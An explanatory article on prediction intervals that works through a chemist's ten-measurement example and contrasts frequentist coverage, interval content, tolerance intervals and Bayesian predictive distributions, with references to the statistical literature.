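# Frequentist, Bayesian and fiducial readings of a prediction interval, and what each lets a user claim

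## What a prediction interval is and what it is not

A prediction interval is a range computed from observed data and meant to contain a quantity not yet observed, such as the next reading of an instrument or the highest river level of the coming year. It has a percentage attached, usually 95, which statisticians call its nominal level. Laboratories use prediction intervals to decide whether a new result looks normal, engineers use them to predict what the next item off a production line will be like, and most regression software prints them on request. Statisticians agree on the arithmetic for the common cases but disagree about what the percentage means, and they have given it three main readings: frequentist, Bayesian and fiducial.

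### Ten measurements and an eleventh

Suppose a chemist has measured one solution ten times and obtained 51, 47, 54, 43, 50, 56, 48, 53, 46 and 52. The chemist will measure it once more and wants a range for the eleventh result. The ten results are a sample of size n = 10, and their average, the sample mean x̄, is 50. The squared distances from 50 add up to 144, and dividing by n − 1 = 9 gives 16. The square root of 16 is the sample standard deviation, s = 4, which measures the spread of the results.

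To infer anything about an eleventh measurement from the first ten, the chemist needs a model, which is an assumption about the process that generates the results. Here the model is that every measurement is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Two numbers, called parameters, determine the curve. They are its centre μ (the population mean) and its spread σ (the population standard deviation). The chemist does not know them and has only the estimates 50 and 4. The model has to cover the eleventh measurement as well as the first ten. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, states in its explanation of prediction intervals that the future sample must come from the same population or process, under the same conditions. If the chemist switches to a bad batch of reagent before the eleventh run, the calculation below no longer applies.

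The 95 percent prediction interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\, s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}} \;=\; 50 \pm 2.262 \times 4 \times \sqrt{1+\frac{1}{10}} \;=\; 50 \pm 9.5,$$

or 40.5 to 59.5.

The interval is centred on the sample mean, and its width is proportional to s, which is in the same unit as the measurements. The square root accounts for two errors. The eleventh measurement will differ from μ by a random amount with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). The sample mean also differs from μ, but averaging ten results reduces the variance of that error to σ²/10. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to σ²(1 + 1/n), where n = 10. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the new measurement, and the 1/n for the chemist's uncertainty about μ.

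If the chemist knew σ, the multiplier would be 1.96 instead of 2.262, since 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. But s comes from only ten results and may be too small by chance. Student's t distribution, which William Gosset worked out under the pen name "Student", allows for this. The US standards institute NIST gives the multiplier as 2.262 for 9 degrees of freedom in its *Reference Tables* (2019). The degrees of freedom are the number of independent deviations from the sample mean, which is n − 1. With 30 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.042.

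Leaving out both allowances is a common mistake. A chemist who treats 50 and 4 as the true parameters gets 50 ± 1.96 × 4, or 42.2 to 57.8. With samples of ten, intervals built this way contain the next measurement only about 90.5 percent of the time. Proschan's *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, a US National Bureau of Standards report of April 1952, opens with the 50 percent version of this error. Textbooks of the day gave a range around the population mean that holds half of all future observations. Proschan warned that experimenters who built the same range from sample estimates and still expected it to hold half "may be seriously deluding themselves".

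The same ten results also yield a 95 percent confidence interval for μ:

$$50 \pm 2.262 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{10}} \;=\; 50 \pm 2.9,$$

or 47.1 to 52.9. The only difference is that the 1 under the root has gone, because μ has no scatter of its own. As the sample grows, 1/n goes to zero and the confidence interval closes on a single point. The prediction interval cannot do this. A chemist with a million measurements would know μ and σ almost perfectly, and the next result would still scatter around μ as widely as before. Proschan tabulated the whole multiplier of s, that is t√(1 + 1/n), and at the 95 percent level it is 2.372 for n = 10, 2.079 for n = 30 and 1.988 for n = 120. It settles at 1.96.

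### Pivots, priors and predictive distributions

It may seem odd that one table of t values serves every chemist, whatever the true μ and σ. The reason lies in the ratio

$$T = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}.$$

Subtracting x̄ cancels μ and dividing by s cancels σ, so T follows Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom for any normal population. This makes T a pivot, meaning a function of the data and the unknown value whose distribution does not depend on the unknown parameters. The interval 40.5 to 59.5 consists of the values of the eleventh measurement for which T lies between −2.262 and 2.262.

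The pivot also yields the standard formal definition. Weisstein, in *Prediction Interval*, an entry in the MathWorld encyclopedia, writes X for the sample, Y for the future observation and θ for the parameters, and requires of the two computed ends L and U that

$$P_\theta[L(X) \le Y \le U(X)] \ge 1-\alpha$$

for every admissible θ, where α is 0.05 for a 95 percent interval. The probability on the left is the method's coverage: the proportion of repetitions in which the interval contains the new observation, when both the sample and the new observation are drawn afresh. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2022), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, call a method exact when its coverage equals the nominal level and conservative when the coverage is at least that high. The chemist's method is exact if the normal model holds. This definition already belongs to the frequentist reading, though.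 It is a statement about a method, and the numbers 40.5 and 59.5 do not appear in it.

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for μ and σ before the data are taken into account. Updating the prior with the ten measurements gives the posterior, the distribution for μ and σ given the data. Each possible pair of μ and σ implies a bell curve for the eleventh measurement. Averaging these curves, weighted by posterior probability, gives the predictive distribution for the eleventh measurement, which contains no unknown parameters. Cutting 2.5 percent of the probability off each end leaves a 95 percent interval.

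Non-Bayesian methods can also give predictive distributions. Tian and colleagues point out that any method that gives an upper bound at every level defines one, since the 90 percent bound can be taken as the point with 90 percent of the distribution below it, and likewise at other levels. They add that, unlike a Bayesian predictive distribution, the result is not in general a conditional distribution of the new observation given the data, though the two may look similar. For the chemist, the pivot gives a predictive distribution with the shape of a t distribution, centred on 50, from which intervals at all other levels can be read. The 50 percent interval runs from 47.1 to 52.9, and the 99 percent interval from 36.4 to 63.6.

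### Prediction, confidence and tolerance intervals

To one decimal place, the 50 percent prediction interval for the eleventh measurement is the same as the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean. A chemist who uses that confidence interval as a 95 percent forecast is therefore using a method that contains the next result slightly less than half the time. The error gets worse with larger samples, because the confidence interval keeps shrinking but the scatter of the next result does not.

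A third kind of range, the tolerance interval, looks just like these two but is meant to contain a stated share of a population. Suppose an engineer has tested a few batteries and must tell a customer what voltages to expect from the whole production. The engineer needs limits that contain at least 95 percent of all the batteries, which neither the mean nor a forecast for one battery provides. No limits computed from a sample can guarantee this, because the sample may be unusual, so a second percentage has to state how often the method succeeds. Young (2017), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, calls the share of the population the content and the second percentage the confidence level. For ten normally distributed measurements, with both set at 95 percent, NIST gives a multiplier of 3.379. Applied to the chemist's data, it produces 50 ± 13.5, or 36.5 to 63.5.

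All three have the form x̄ ± ks, and only the multiplier k changes with the question.

| Interval | Question | k for n = 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, 95% | Where is the population mean? | 0.715 | 47.1 to 52.9 |
| Prediction, 95% | Where will the next measurement fall? | 2.372 | 40.5 to 59.5 |
| Tolerance, 95% content with 95% confidence | Which limits hold at least 95% of all measurements? | 3.379 | 36.5 to 63.5 |

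They also respond differently to more data. Here are the half-widths if s stays at 4:

| Sample size | Confidence | Prediction | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.9 | 62.2 | 150.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.0 |

With unlimited data, the confidence column goes to zero, while the prediction and tolerance columns both approach 7.8, which is 1.96 × 4. Once μ and σ are known, there is no estimation error to allow for, so the limits that contain 95 percent of the population also contain the next measurement with probability 0.95. With ten measurements, the prediction and tolerance intervals still differ widely. The tolerance interval there nearly matches the 99 percent prediction interval, 36.4 to 63.6, by coincidence. A reader who sees only the two end points cannot tell which kind of interval they belong to.

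### Three kinds of unknown

Confidence and prediction intervals concern different kinds of unknown, and this affects more than their width. The mean μ is a parameter, which the model treats as a fixed number and no instrument can read directly. More measurements bring the estimate closer to μ, but the chemist can never check the confidence interval against μ itself.

The model treats the eleventh measurement, which the chemist has not yet made, as a random draw. After making it, the chemist can record a hit if the interval contains the measured value and a miss if it does not. Over a year of such forecasts, the chemist can compare the share of hits with 95 percent, a check that is not possible with confidence intervals for μ.

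The usual definitions refer to future observations, so they omit outcomes that already exist but have not been seen. Suppose a colleague ran the eleventh measurement this morning and sealed the result in an envelope. The result is now as fixed as μ, but anyone can open the envelope and read it, which is impossible with μ. Many practical predictions are of this kind. A blood sample already has its composition while the doctor waits for the laboratory's report, and a missing entry in an old record had a definite value when the clerk failed to copy it.

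The same formula applies to the result in the envelope as to tomorrow's measurement. It requires only that the eleventh result came independently from the same population and that its value did not influence the interval. But with the envelope, nothing random remains. The sample has fixed the ends of the interval at 40.5 and 59.5, and the result is already a definite number, such as 46, which lies inside the interval, or 61, which lies outside. The three readings disagree on whether "95 percent" can still describe this particular interval and result, or only the method behind them.

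### Origin of the interval and its name

Prediction intervals were in use before they had that name. In *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference*, Fisher (1935) took n observations from a normal population and used the pivot T to derive the distribution of one more observation "not yet made", without any prior. He noted that the argument, which had earlier concerned a parameter, now concerned an observation. In the same year, G. A. Baker studied how often the mean of a second sample falls within a given multiple of the first sample's standard deviation from the first mean. Tian and colleagues credit Baker with implicitly giving the correct frequentist interpretation of Fisher's interval. In 1941, S. S. Wilks reached the same formula while studying the sample size needed to set tolerance limits, and described its limits as containing a stated proportion of the population on average.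 Proschan showed in the 1952 report that this description is equivalent to the forecast of a single new observation, but still called the range "a confidence interval for a single future observation". In the published version of 1953, Proschan proposed the present name because "confidence interval" generally refers to population parameters. According to Tian and colleagues, this seems to be the first use of "prediction interval", and the term spread through engineering and applied statistics journals from the late 1960s.

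### Three readings of "40.5 to 59.5, 95 percent"

On the frequentist reading, the range 40.5 to 59.5 comes from a method that produces a range containing the eleventh measurement in 95 percent of repetitions, each with a new sample of ten and a new eleventh measurement.

On the Bayesian reading, the eleventh measurement lies between 40.5 and 59.5 with probability 0.95, given these ten measurements, the normal model and a suitable prior for μ and σ.

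On the fiducial reading, the future value has a 0.95 probability of lying in this particular range, 40.5 to 59.5. That probability comes from the known distribution of the pivot and requires no prior.

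## The frequentist reading: how often the method succeeds

On the frequentist reading, 95 percent is the success rate of the method that turned ten measurements into the range 40.5 to 59.5. The rate would be the same if the measurements had been different and produced another range.

### Deriving the coverage of the chemist's interval

Coverage treats all eleven measurements as random. In each repetition, ten of them move the interval about, and the eleventh is the target.

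Write Y for the eleventh measurement. The derivation has four steps.

1. Y and x̄ are both centred on μ, so their difference is normal with mean 0. Its variance is σ²(1 + 1/10). Dividing by the standard deviation gives Z = (Y − x̄)/(σ√1.1), a standard normal variable.
2. For samples of ten from a normal distribution, V = 9s²/σ² follows the chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of nine squared independent standard normal variables. V is independent of x̄. It is also independent of Y, which played no part in computing s.
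3. Dividing Z by √(V/9) cancels σ and leaves T = (Y − x̄)/(s√1.1). A standard normal variable divided by the root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom has Student's t distribution by definition. So T lies between −2.262 and 2.262 with probability 0.95.
4. Multiplying through by s√1.1 and adding x̄ describes the same event in terms of Y:

$$P_{\mu,\sigma}\left(\bar{x} - 2.372\,s \;\le\; Y \;\le\; \bar{x} + 2.372\,s\right) = 0.95 \quad \text{for every } \mu \text{ and } \sigma.$$

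The words "for every μ and σ" are essential. If a method succeeded 99 percent of the time for small σ and 80 percent for large σ, a chemist who did not know σ could not state a single success rate for the method.

The repetitions can be different experiments. Jerzy Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) makes this point about confidence intervals, and it also applies to predictions. A statistician may deal with a thousand problems, each with its own population and unknown. If the method used in each has the same probability of success, the share of correct statements will approach that probability. The chemist's record of hits and misses can therefore mix solutions, instruments and sample sizes.

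It cannot include populations that are far from normal, however, and a large sample does not help with those. *Predicting a Future Observation*, a university handout, contrasts confidence intervals with prediction intervals on this point. Averages of many measurements are close to normal for most populations, so the success rate of a confidence interval for the mean approaches the stated rate as the sample grows. A prediction interval is about a single measurement, and more data does not change the shape of the population it comes from. If results are spread evenly between two limits, then even with unlimited data the 95 percent interval is wider than the whole range of possible results and always contains the next one, while the 50 percent interval succeeds only 39 percent of the time. Intervals built from ranks alone do not assume a normal population.

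### Methods that are only approximately right

The chemist's method is exact under the normal model. Exact coverage is often impossible for counts, because they take only whole values. The number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin lies between 7 and 13 with probability 0.885 and between 6 and 14 with probability 0.959. No range gives exactly 0.95, so a careful forecaster uses 6 to 14, which is conservative. Tian and colleagues define a third category, asymptotically correct, for methods whose coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows. They also warn that some writers, especially on nonparametric methods, use "exact" for what Tian and colleagues call "conservative".

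The shortcut that gave 42.2 to 57.8 is called the plug-in method because it uses the estimates in place of the true parameters. It is the common asymptotically correct method, and its coverage follows directly from the pivot. The interval contains Y when Y is within 1.96s of x̄, which means that T is within 1.96/√1.1 = 1.869 of zero. The t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom has probability 0.905 in that range. Most of the shortfall from 95 percent comes from treating s as σ, since a chemist who kept the factor √1.1 and only replaced 2.262 with 1.96 would get 91.8 percent coverage.

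| Sample size | Coverage of x̄ ± 1.96s | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.2% | 9.8 |
| 10 | 90.5% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 92.9% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 94.2% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 94.6% | 0.4 |

Doubling the sample roughly halves the shortfall, so the error is of order 1/n. This is faster than one might expect, since x̄ and s miss their targets by amounts that shrink only like 1/√n. The explanation is that coverage averages over samples. When s is too large the interval catches too much, when s is too small it catches too little, and to a first approximation the two errors cancel. Tian and colleagues expand the coverage in a Taylor series to find what remains after the cancelling. There are two remainders. One comes from any bias in the estimates. The other comes from their variance, combined with the curvature of the bell curve: an interval that is 10 percent too short loses more probability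 than an interval 10 percent too long gains, because the curve is lower further out. Both remainders are proportional to 1/n. For the normal case they add up to

$$\text{coverage} \approx 0.95 - \frac{z\,\varphi(z)\,(z^2+3)}{2n} = 0.95 - \frac{0.39}{n},$$

where z = 1.96 and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Of the 0.39, the scatter of s accounts for 0.22, the scatter of x̄ for 0.11, and the slight tendency of s to fall below σ for 0.06. At n = 10 the formula predicts a shortfall of 3.9 points, a little less than the true 4.5.

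Where no pivot is available, a statistician can correct the plug-in method by simulation. Tian and colleagues describe a procedure that Rudolf Beran proposed in 1990. The computer draws artificial samples from the fitted model, computes a plug-in interval from each, and counts how often the interval contains a new artificial observation. The statistician then raises the nominal level until the simulated success rate is 95 percent. Under regularity conditions, this reduces the error from order 1/n to order 1/n². For the chemist's data, it would raise the nominal level to 98.2 percent, which gives the interval 40.5 to 59.5 again. Lawless and Fredette (2005), in *Frequentist prediction intervals and predictive distributions*, used pivots and simulation to produce whole predictive distributions that are calibrated in the same frequentist sense.

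In some problems, the plug-in method never becomes correct, however large the sample. Tian, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the Number of Future Events*, give the example of a manufacturer that put 10,000 units of a product into service and recorded 80 failures in 48 months. Management wanted an interval for the number of failures among the other 9,920 units over the next 12 months. The plug-in method estimates each unit's probability of failing, then treats the count as binomial with that probability. A larger fleet gives a better estimate of the probability, but any error in the estimate is multiplied by more units. The error in the predicted count and the binomial scatter of the count therefore both grow like √n, where n is the number of units, and the error never becomes negligible. If v is the variance of that error divided by the binomial variance, the limiting coverage of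 a 95 percent upper bound is Φ(1.645/√(1 + v)), where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. With v = 1 the bound succeeds 88 percent of the time, and as v grows its success rate falls toward 50 percent. Tian, Meng and colleagues prove that calibration by simulation is asymptotically correct here.

### The content of 40.5 to 59.5

So far the sample has been random. Now the chemist has the ten measurements, the interval is 40.5 to 59.5, and the eleventh measurement is due tomorrow. One random thing remains, and a frequentist can attach a probability to it. Tomorrow's result is a draw from the normal population, and the probability that it will fall between two fixed numbers is an ordinary area under a curve:

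$$C = \Phi\!\left(\frac{59.5-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{40.5-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is the content of the interval, and it depends on μ and σ, which the chemist does not know. If μ and σ equal their estimates, 50 and 4, each end lies 2.37 standard deviations from μ and the content is 98 percent. If they are 53 and 6, the upper end is 1.08 standard deviations above μ and the lower end is 2.08 below it, so the content is 86.0 − 1.9, or about 84 percent.

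| True mean | True standard deviation | Content of 40.5 to 59.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 99.8% |
| 50 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 50 | 5 | 94.2% |
| 53 | 4 | 94.7% |
| 50 | 6 | 88.6% |
| 53 | 6 | 84.2% |

A population with mean 53 and standard deviation 6 would rarely produce data like the chemist's. The sample mean would be 1.6 standard errors below the population mean, and only about 9 percent of samples from such a population have an s of 4 or less. But ten measurements are too few to rule that population out.

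Coverage is the average of the content over all samples. Tian, Meng and colleagues call the content the conditional coverage probability and the coverage the unconditional coverage probability. They point out that the content is a random variable because it depends on the data, while coverage is a fixed property of the method, so they compare methods by coverage.

Content that averages 95 percent can still vary widely from sample to sample. For samples of ten, it exceeds 95 percent about two times in three. The shortfalls are rarer but larger, and in the worst 5 percent of samples the content is below about 83 percent. As the sample grows, the content settles near 95 percent, but the chance that it falls below 95 percent rises toward one half. In *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, Zhang and Politis (2020) found that a popular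 method in linear regression, which builds intervals by resampling the residuals, also has about a 50 percent chance of producing an interval with too little content. They argue that a good prediction uses all the data, so statisticians should judge an interval by its success rate given the data in hand, and they propose a modified method that also controls the risk of falling short.

The distinction matters to anyone who computes limits once and keeps using them. Suppose the laboratory adopts 40.5 to 59.5 as its normal range and checks the next thousand results against it. Every check relies on the same sample of ten, so the share of results inside the range will approach the interval's content, not its 95 percent coverage. If μ is 53 and σ is 6, about 158 sound results will fall outside the range, where the laboratory expected 50. To get 95 percent over the long run, it would have to take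 a new sample of ten for each forecast.

It is hard to tell from the data whether this sample is one of the bad ones. The obvious way to estimate the content is to put 50 and 4 into the formula, which gives 98.2 percent. But the ends of the interval are always 2.372s from x̄, so this calculation gives 98.2 percent for every sample of ten, good or bad. That figure is also about three percentage points higher than the average content.

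### Parameters and settled outcomes

The chemist also has a 95 percent confidence interval for μ, from 47.1 to 52.9. This interval has no counterpart to the prediction interval's content. The reason is the definition of probability in Neyman's 1937 paper, the founding work on confidence intervals.

In Neyman's system, one starts with a set of possible cases and a way of measuring its parts. The probability of a property is the share of the set that has it. A random variable takes different values in different cases, while a constant takes the same value in all of them. A constant therefore lies between two given numbers in all cases or in none, so its probability of lying there is 1 or 0. One of Neyman's examples was the thousandth decimal of π, which is a constant even though Neyman did not know the digit. A digit picked at random from the expansion of π would be a random variable, and the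 thousandth decimal would be one of its values. The average income of people living in London in 1935 was another constant.

Before sampling, the ends of a confidence interval for a parameter μ are random variables, so it makes sense to state the probability that they will enclose μ. Neyman then supposed that a statistician had drawn the sample and obtained the limits 1 and 2, and asked whether μ lies between them with the stated probability. His answer was "obviously in the negative", because the limits and μ are now all constants. The probability is 1 if μ lies between 1 and 2 and 0 if it does not. Neyman dismissed such probabilities as useless, since a plain inequality expresses the same thing.

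Prediction and confidence intervals differ most in what they let a frequentist claim after the data arrive. Both have a success rate beforehand. Once a confidence interval has been computed, the probability that it contains the parameter is either 0 or 1. The probability that a computed prediction interval contains tomorrow's measurement can still lie between 0 and 1, at 0.98 or 0.84 for example. Its value is unknown, but it can be estimated and bounded like any other unknown feature of the population.

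That advantage lasts only until the measurement takes place. Even while the result is sealed in the envelope, it is already a constant, like μ or the thousandth decimal of π. The content of 40.5 to 59.5 has not changed, but it now describes a new draw from the population, not this result, which is either inside the range or outside it.

Medical and economic studies often deal with outcomes of this settled kind. *On the relationship between prediction intervals, tests of sharp nulls and inference* (2025) gives an example of a treatment's effect on one person. Without treatment, the person's score would be a draw from a standard normal distribution. Treatment doubles the score, so the effect equals the untreated score. An investigator sees only the treated score and reports it plus or minus 1.96 as a 95 percent prediction interval for the effect. If the untreated score is 1, the investigator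 sees 2 and reports 0.04 to 3.96, which contains the effect. If the untreated score is 2.5, the investigator sees 5 and reports 3.04 to 6.96, which misses it. The interval contains the effect exactly when the untreated score lies within 1.96 of zero, which has probability 0.95. For any particular value of the effect, however, the success rate is either 1 or 0. It is 95 percent only when averaged over the distribution of possible effects.

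Coverage applies equally to future and settled outcomes. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Random Unknowns via Modifications of Extended Likelihood*, treat future observations, missing data and potential outcomes such as the untreated score as one class of random unknowns, and develop intervals that maintain their coverage for all of them. Whether the outcome is settled matters only when someone asks for the probability that one particular interval contains one particular outcome.

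Neyman's answer of 0 or 1 depends on his definition of probability, and other sensible definitions may give other values. Neyman wrote that several theories of probability could be legitimate even if they contradicted one another, as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometries do. The paper names the rival theory of the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, in which economic knowledge could give any fraction as the probability that the average London income lay within certain limits. Neyman held that such a calculation had to be wrong or belong to a different theory. A critic of the 0-or-1 position can therefore accept all of Neyman's mathematics and reject only his definition.

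### Buying a guarantee about content

A user who will apply one set of limits many times needs some assurance about content, and a tolerance interval provides it. The statistician chooses the multiplier k so that x̄ ± ks has a content of at least 95 percent in 95 percent of samples. NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals*, from the documentation of a statistics program, gives a formula by W. G. Howe that shows where the extra width comes from. It is a product of three factors. For ten measurements they are

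$$k = \underbrace{1.96\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{10}}}_{2.056} \times \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{9}{3.325}}}_{1.645} \times \underbrace{\sqrt{1+\frac{10-3-3.325}{2(10+1)^2}}}_{1.008} = 3.41.$$

The first factor, the normal multiplier with the usual allowance for the error in x̄, would be enough if s were equal to σ. The second protects against an s that is too small. A chi-squared variable with 9 degrees of freedom falls below 3.325 only 5 percent of the time, so multiplying s by 1.645 gives a pessimistic estimate of σ, which for the chemist is 6.6 instead of 4. The third is a small correction. Howe's formula is an approximation, but its result differs by less than 1 percent from the 3.379 that NIST tabulates for the same case, and both round to 3.4.

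With the tabulated factor, the limits are 36.5 to 63.5, which makes the tolerance interval 42 percent wider than the prediction interval from the same ten measurements. The extra width helps when the sample gives poor estimates of μ and σ. If μ is 53 and σ is 6, for example, the prediction interval contains 84 percent of the population and the tolerance interval 96 percent. A chemist who needs to forecast one measurement does not need an interval this wide, since the tolerance interval would contain the next result about 99 percent of the time.

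The second 95 percent is also a success rate over samples. If σ were 7 and μ 53, the limits 36.5 to 63.5 would contain only 92 percent of the population, and the chemist's sample would be one of the failures. Once the limits are fixed, the share of the population they contain is a constant, so on Neyman's definition the claim that this share is at least 95 percent has probability 0 or 1. A tolerance interval replaces a statement about the average share with one about the minimum share, but the method's success rate is still not the probability that one particular set of limits succeeds.

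Sometimes the limits come first. An engineer has a specification, a sample of parts and the question of what share of all parts will meet it. Hoang-Nguyen-Thuy and Krishnamoorthy (2021), in *Estimation of the probability content in a specified interval using fiducial approach*, supply confidence limits for that share. For a normal population and a specification from L to U, their method simulates the quantity

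$$Q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{W(U-\bar{x})}{s} + \frac{Z}{\sqrt{n}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{W(L-\bar{x})}{s} + \frac{Z}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where Z is a standard normal variable and W is the square root of an independent chi-squared variable divided by its n − 1 degrees of freedom. Each draw of Z and W corresponds to a possible error in x̄ and in s, and so to a possible population with its own content. After many draws, the 5th percentile of Q is a lower limit for the content with a confidence of 95 percent. The construction is fiducial, but Hoang-Nguyen-Thuy and Krishnamoorthy judge it by how often it succeeds. In simulations with samples of ten, two-sided 95 percent limits that cut 2.5 percent from each end of Q contained the true content between 92.6 and 95.0 percent of the time. The distribution of Q has a long lower tail, so they moved the cuts to 3.4 percent at the lower end and 1.6 percent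 at the upper. The success rates then ranged from 94.2 to 95.6 percent.

One example concerns USB connectors whose width must be between 6.88 and 6.92 millimetres. Forty connectors had a mean width of 6.8989 millimetres and a standard deviation of 0.0056. An older test, which compares the specification with a tolerance-type interval, showed with 99 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of all connectors meet the specification. At the same confidence, the direct method showed that at least 99 percent do. The older test is weaker because it also requires the share of connectors that are too narrow and the share that are too wide to each be small, which the engineer had not asked for.

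The chemist can apply the same simulation to the interval from 40.5 to 59.5. The 5th percentile of Q is then about 0.83, so the chemist can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 83 percent of the population lies in this interval. The limit is exact here because the ends of the interval are x̄ ± 2.372s. Substituting them for L and U removes x̄ and s from Q, which leaves the distribution of the interval's content over repeated samples. For the same reason, every sample of ten gives the same 83 percent. In 5 percent of samples the interval contains less than that, and the chemist's sample may or may not be one of them.

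### What the reading permits and withholds

The handout that warns about large samples also shows how a user may word a result. A researcher gave glucose to four diabetic rats with an implanted artificial pancreas and measured blood sugar levels of 266, 149, 161 and 220 an hour later. The 95 percent prediction interval for another rat runs from 5.6 to 392.4. According to the handout, the researcher may predict "with 95% confidence" that the new rat's level will fall in this range, because the method succeeds in 95 percent of identically run experiments. "Confidence" here refers to this success rate, the method's coverage. The claim also requires the rats to be independent draws from one normal population, a condition that users tend to leave out and cannot test with only four rats.

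Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, described the purpose of such claims as guiding action. In his account, people first notice that some relative frequencies are stable, such as those in tosses of a loaded die or in an insurance company's mortality tables. They then guess the chance mechanism that produces these frequencies and check the guess. Finally, they use the mechanism to find rules for adjusting their actions to observations. Neyman called this adjustment "inductive behavior", in contrast to Fisher's "inductive reasoning". Neyman regarded what counts as a success, and how much it is worth, as a subjective matter outside mathematics.

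The frequentist reading suits a laboratory that makes hundreds of forecasts. If the laboratory computes each 95% prediction interval from a fresh sample and investigates the instrument whenever the new result falls outside it, about one in twenty results from a working instrument will lead to a needless investigation. The laboratory can plan for these investigations without judging how likely any particular forecast is to succeed.

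Under this reading, the chemist cannot say that tomorrow's measurement has a 95 percent chance of falling between 40.5 and 59.5. The actual chance is the interval's content, which is almost never exactly 95 percent. A chemist who announced "95 percent" with every new interval would be right on average but slightly or badly wrong each time. For a sealed result or for μ, even the average would have to be taken over cases other than the one at hand. Some statisticians still argue for giving the 95 percent to a single computed interval, but coverage alone is not enough to support their arguments.

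The method also doesn't use what the chemist may know from elsewhere. Suppose years of work with similar solutions suggest that σ is close to 6, so that s = 4 is probably a fluke. The coverage of the t interval is still 95 percent over all samples, but when σ is 6 and s is 4, an interval of this width contains the next measurement only 87 percent of the time. If the chemist knew σ exactly, they could use it in place of s. Usually such knowledge is vaguer, and the frequentist formula cannot include it. Bayes's theorem can, and Neyman called it a theoretically perfect solution when the parameters really are random variables with a known distribution, which he thought was very rare.

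## The Bayesian reading: probability given the data

On the Bayesian reading, the 95 percent attached to the range 40.5 to 59.5 is a degree of belief, given the ten results, the normal model and a prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) calls this credence and distinguishes it from chance, which is a frequency or tendency in the world. A person can have a credence about anything they are unsure of, including a fixed μ, to which chance in this sense does not apply.

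### Averaging the model over the posterior

Suppose a laboratory buys an instrument with an unknown bias θ and tests it on a standard whose true value is zero. Each reading is normal with mean θ and variance 1. According to the maker's records, the biases of its instruments follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the laboratory uses this distribution as its prior for θ. It takes one reading, x, and wants a 95 percent interval for the next one, Y.

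1. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior density of each θ by the density of x under that θ. The product is proportional to exp(−θ²/2) × exp(−(x − θ)²/2). As a function of θ, this is proportional to exp(−(θ − x/2)²), so the posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2.
2. Each θ implies a bell curve p(y | θ) for the next reading. The first reading has no further bearing on Y once θ is given, so the predictive distribution is the average of these curves, weighted by the posterior:

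$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta.$$

3. The next reading is θ plus a fresh error. Given x, these are independent, with variances 1/2 and 1. Y is therefore normal with mean x/2 and variance 1.5, and the interval is x/2 ± 1.96 × √1.5, or x/2 ± 2.40.

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the same split for regression, where the predictive variance is the measurement noise plus the uncertainty about the parameters.

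If the first reading is 3, the interval runs from −0.90 to 3.90. It is centred on 1.5 because large biases are rare among these instruments, so part of the 3 is probably error. A frequentist would use the pivot Y − X, which has variance 2 whatever θ is, and report x ± 2.77, or 0.23 to 5.77.

The chemist can use the same method to include the knowledge that σ is usually close to 6. Suppose the chemist treats this knowledge as equivalent to 20 degrees of freedom and has no particular view of μ. With a standard form of prior, the posterior weights the two sources by their degrees of freedom. The combined variance is (20 × 36 + 9 × 16)/29 = 29.8, so the standard deviation is 5.46 instead of 4. The t multiplier for 29 degrees of freedom is 2.045, and the interval becomes 50 ± 11.7, or 38.3 to 61.7.

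### Fixed data and three kinds of unknown

Frequentist coverage and Bayesian credibility are probabilities of the same event under different conditions. Coverage is a joint probability over the sample and the new observation, while credibility is conditional on the sample the user has already observed (Deliu and Liseo, 2025, *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*). Bayesians hold the data fixed because the data are the one thing the user knows. Once the laboratory has read 3, its first reading is no longer uncertain, and the other readings it might have obtained do not enter the calculation.

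Everything else is unknown, and the Bayesian treats all of it the same way. If a colleague took the second reading this morning and sealed it in an envelope, the laboratory still gives 0.95 to the range from −0.90 to 3.90, because its information has not changed. The colleague, who has seen the number, gives 0 or 1. These probabilities do not contradict each other, because they are based on different information. The laboratory can also say that the bias θ lies between 0.11 and 2.89 with probability 0.95, even though θ was fixed before the instrument left the factory. A Bayesian could likewise give a posterior distribution to the average London income in Neyman's example, which Neyman treated as a constant with no probability except 0 or 1.

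The content of a prediction interval is the share of the population that lies inside it. Content depends on the unknown parameters, so for a Bayesian it has a posterior distribution, and the mean of that distribution is the interval's credibility, the Bayesian 95 percent. Coverage is also an average of content, but it is taken over repeated samples from a fixed population instead of over possible populations given the observed sample.

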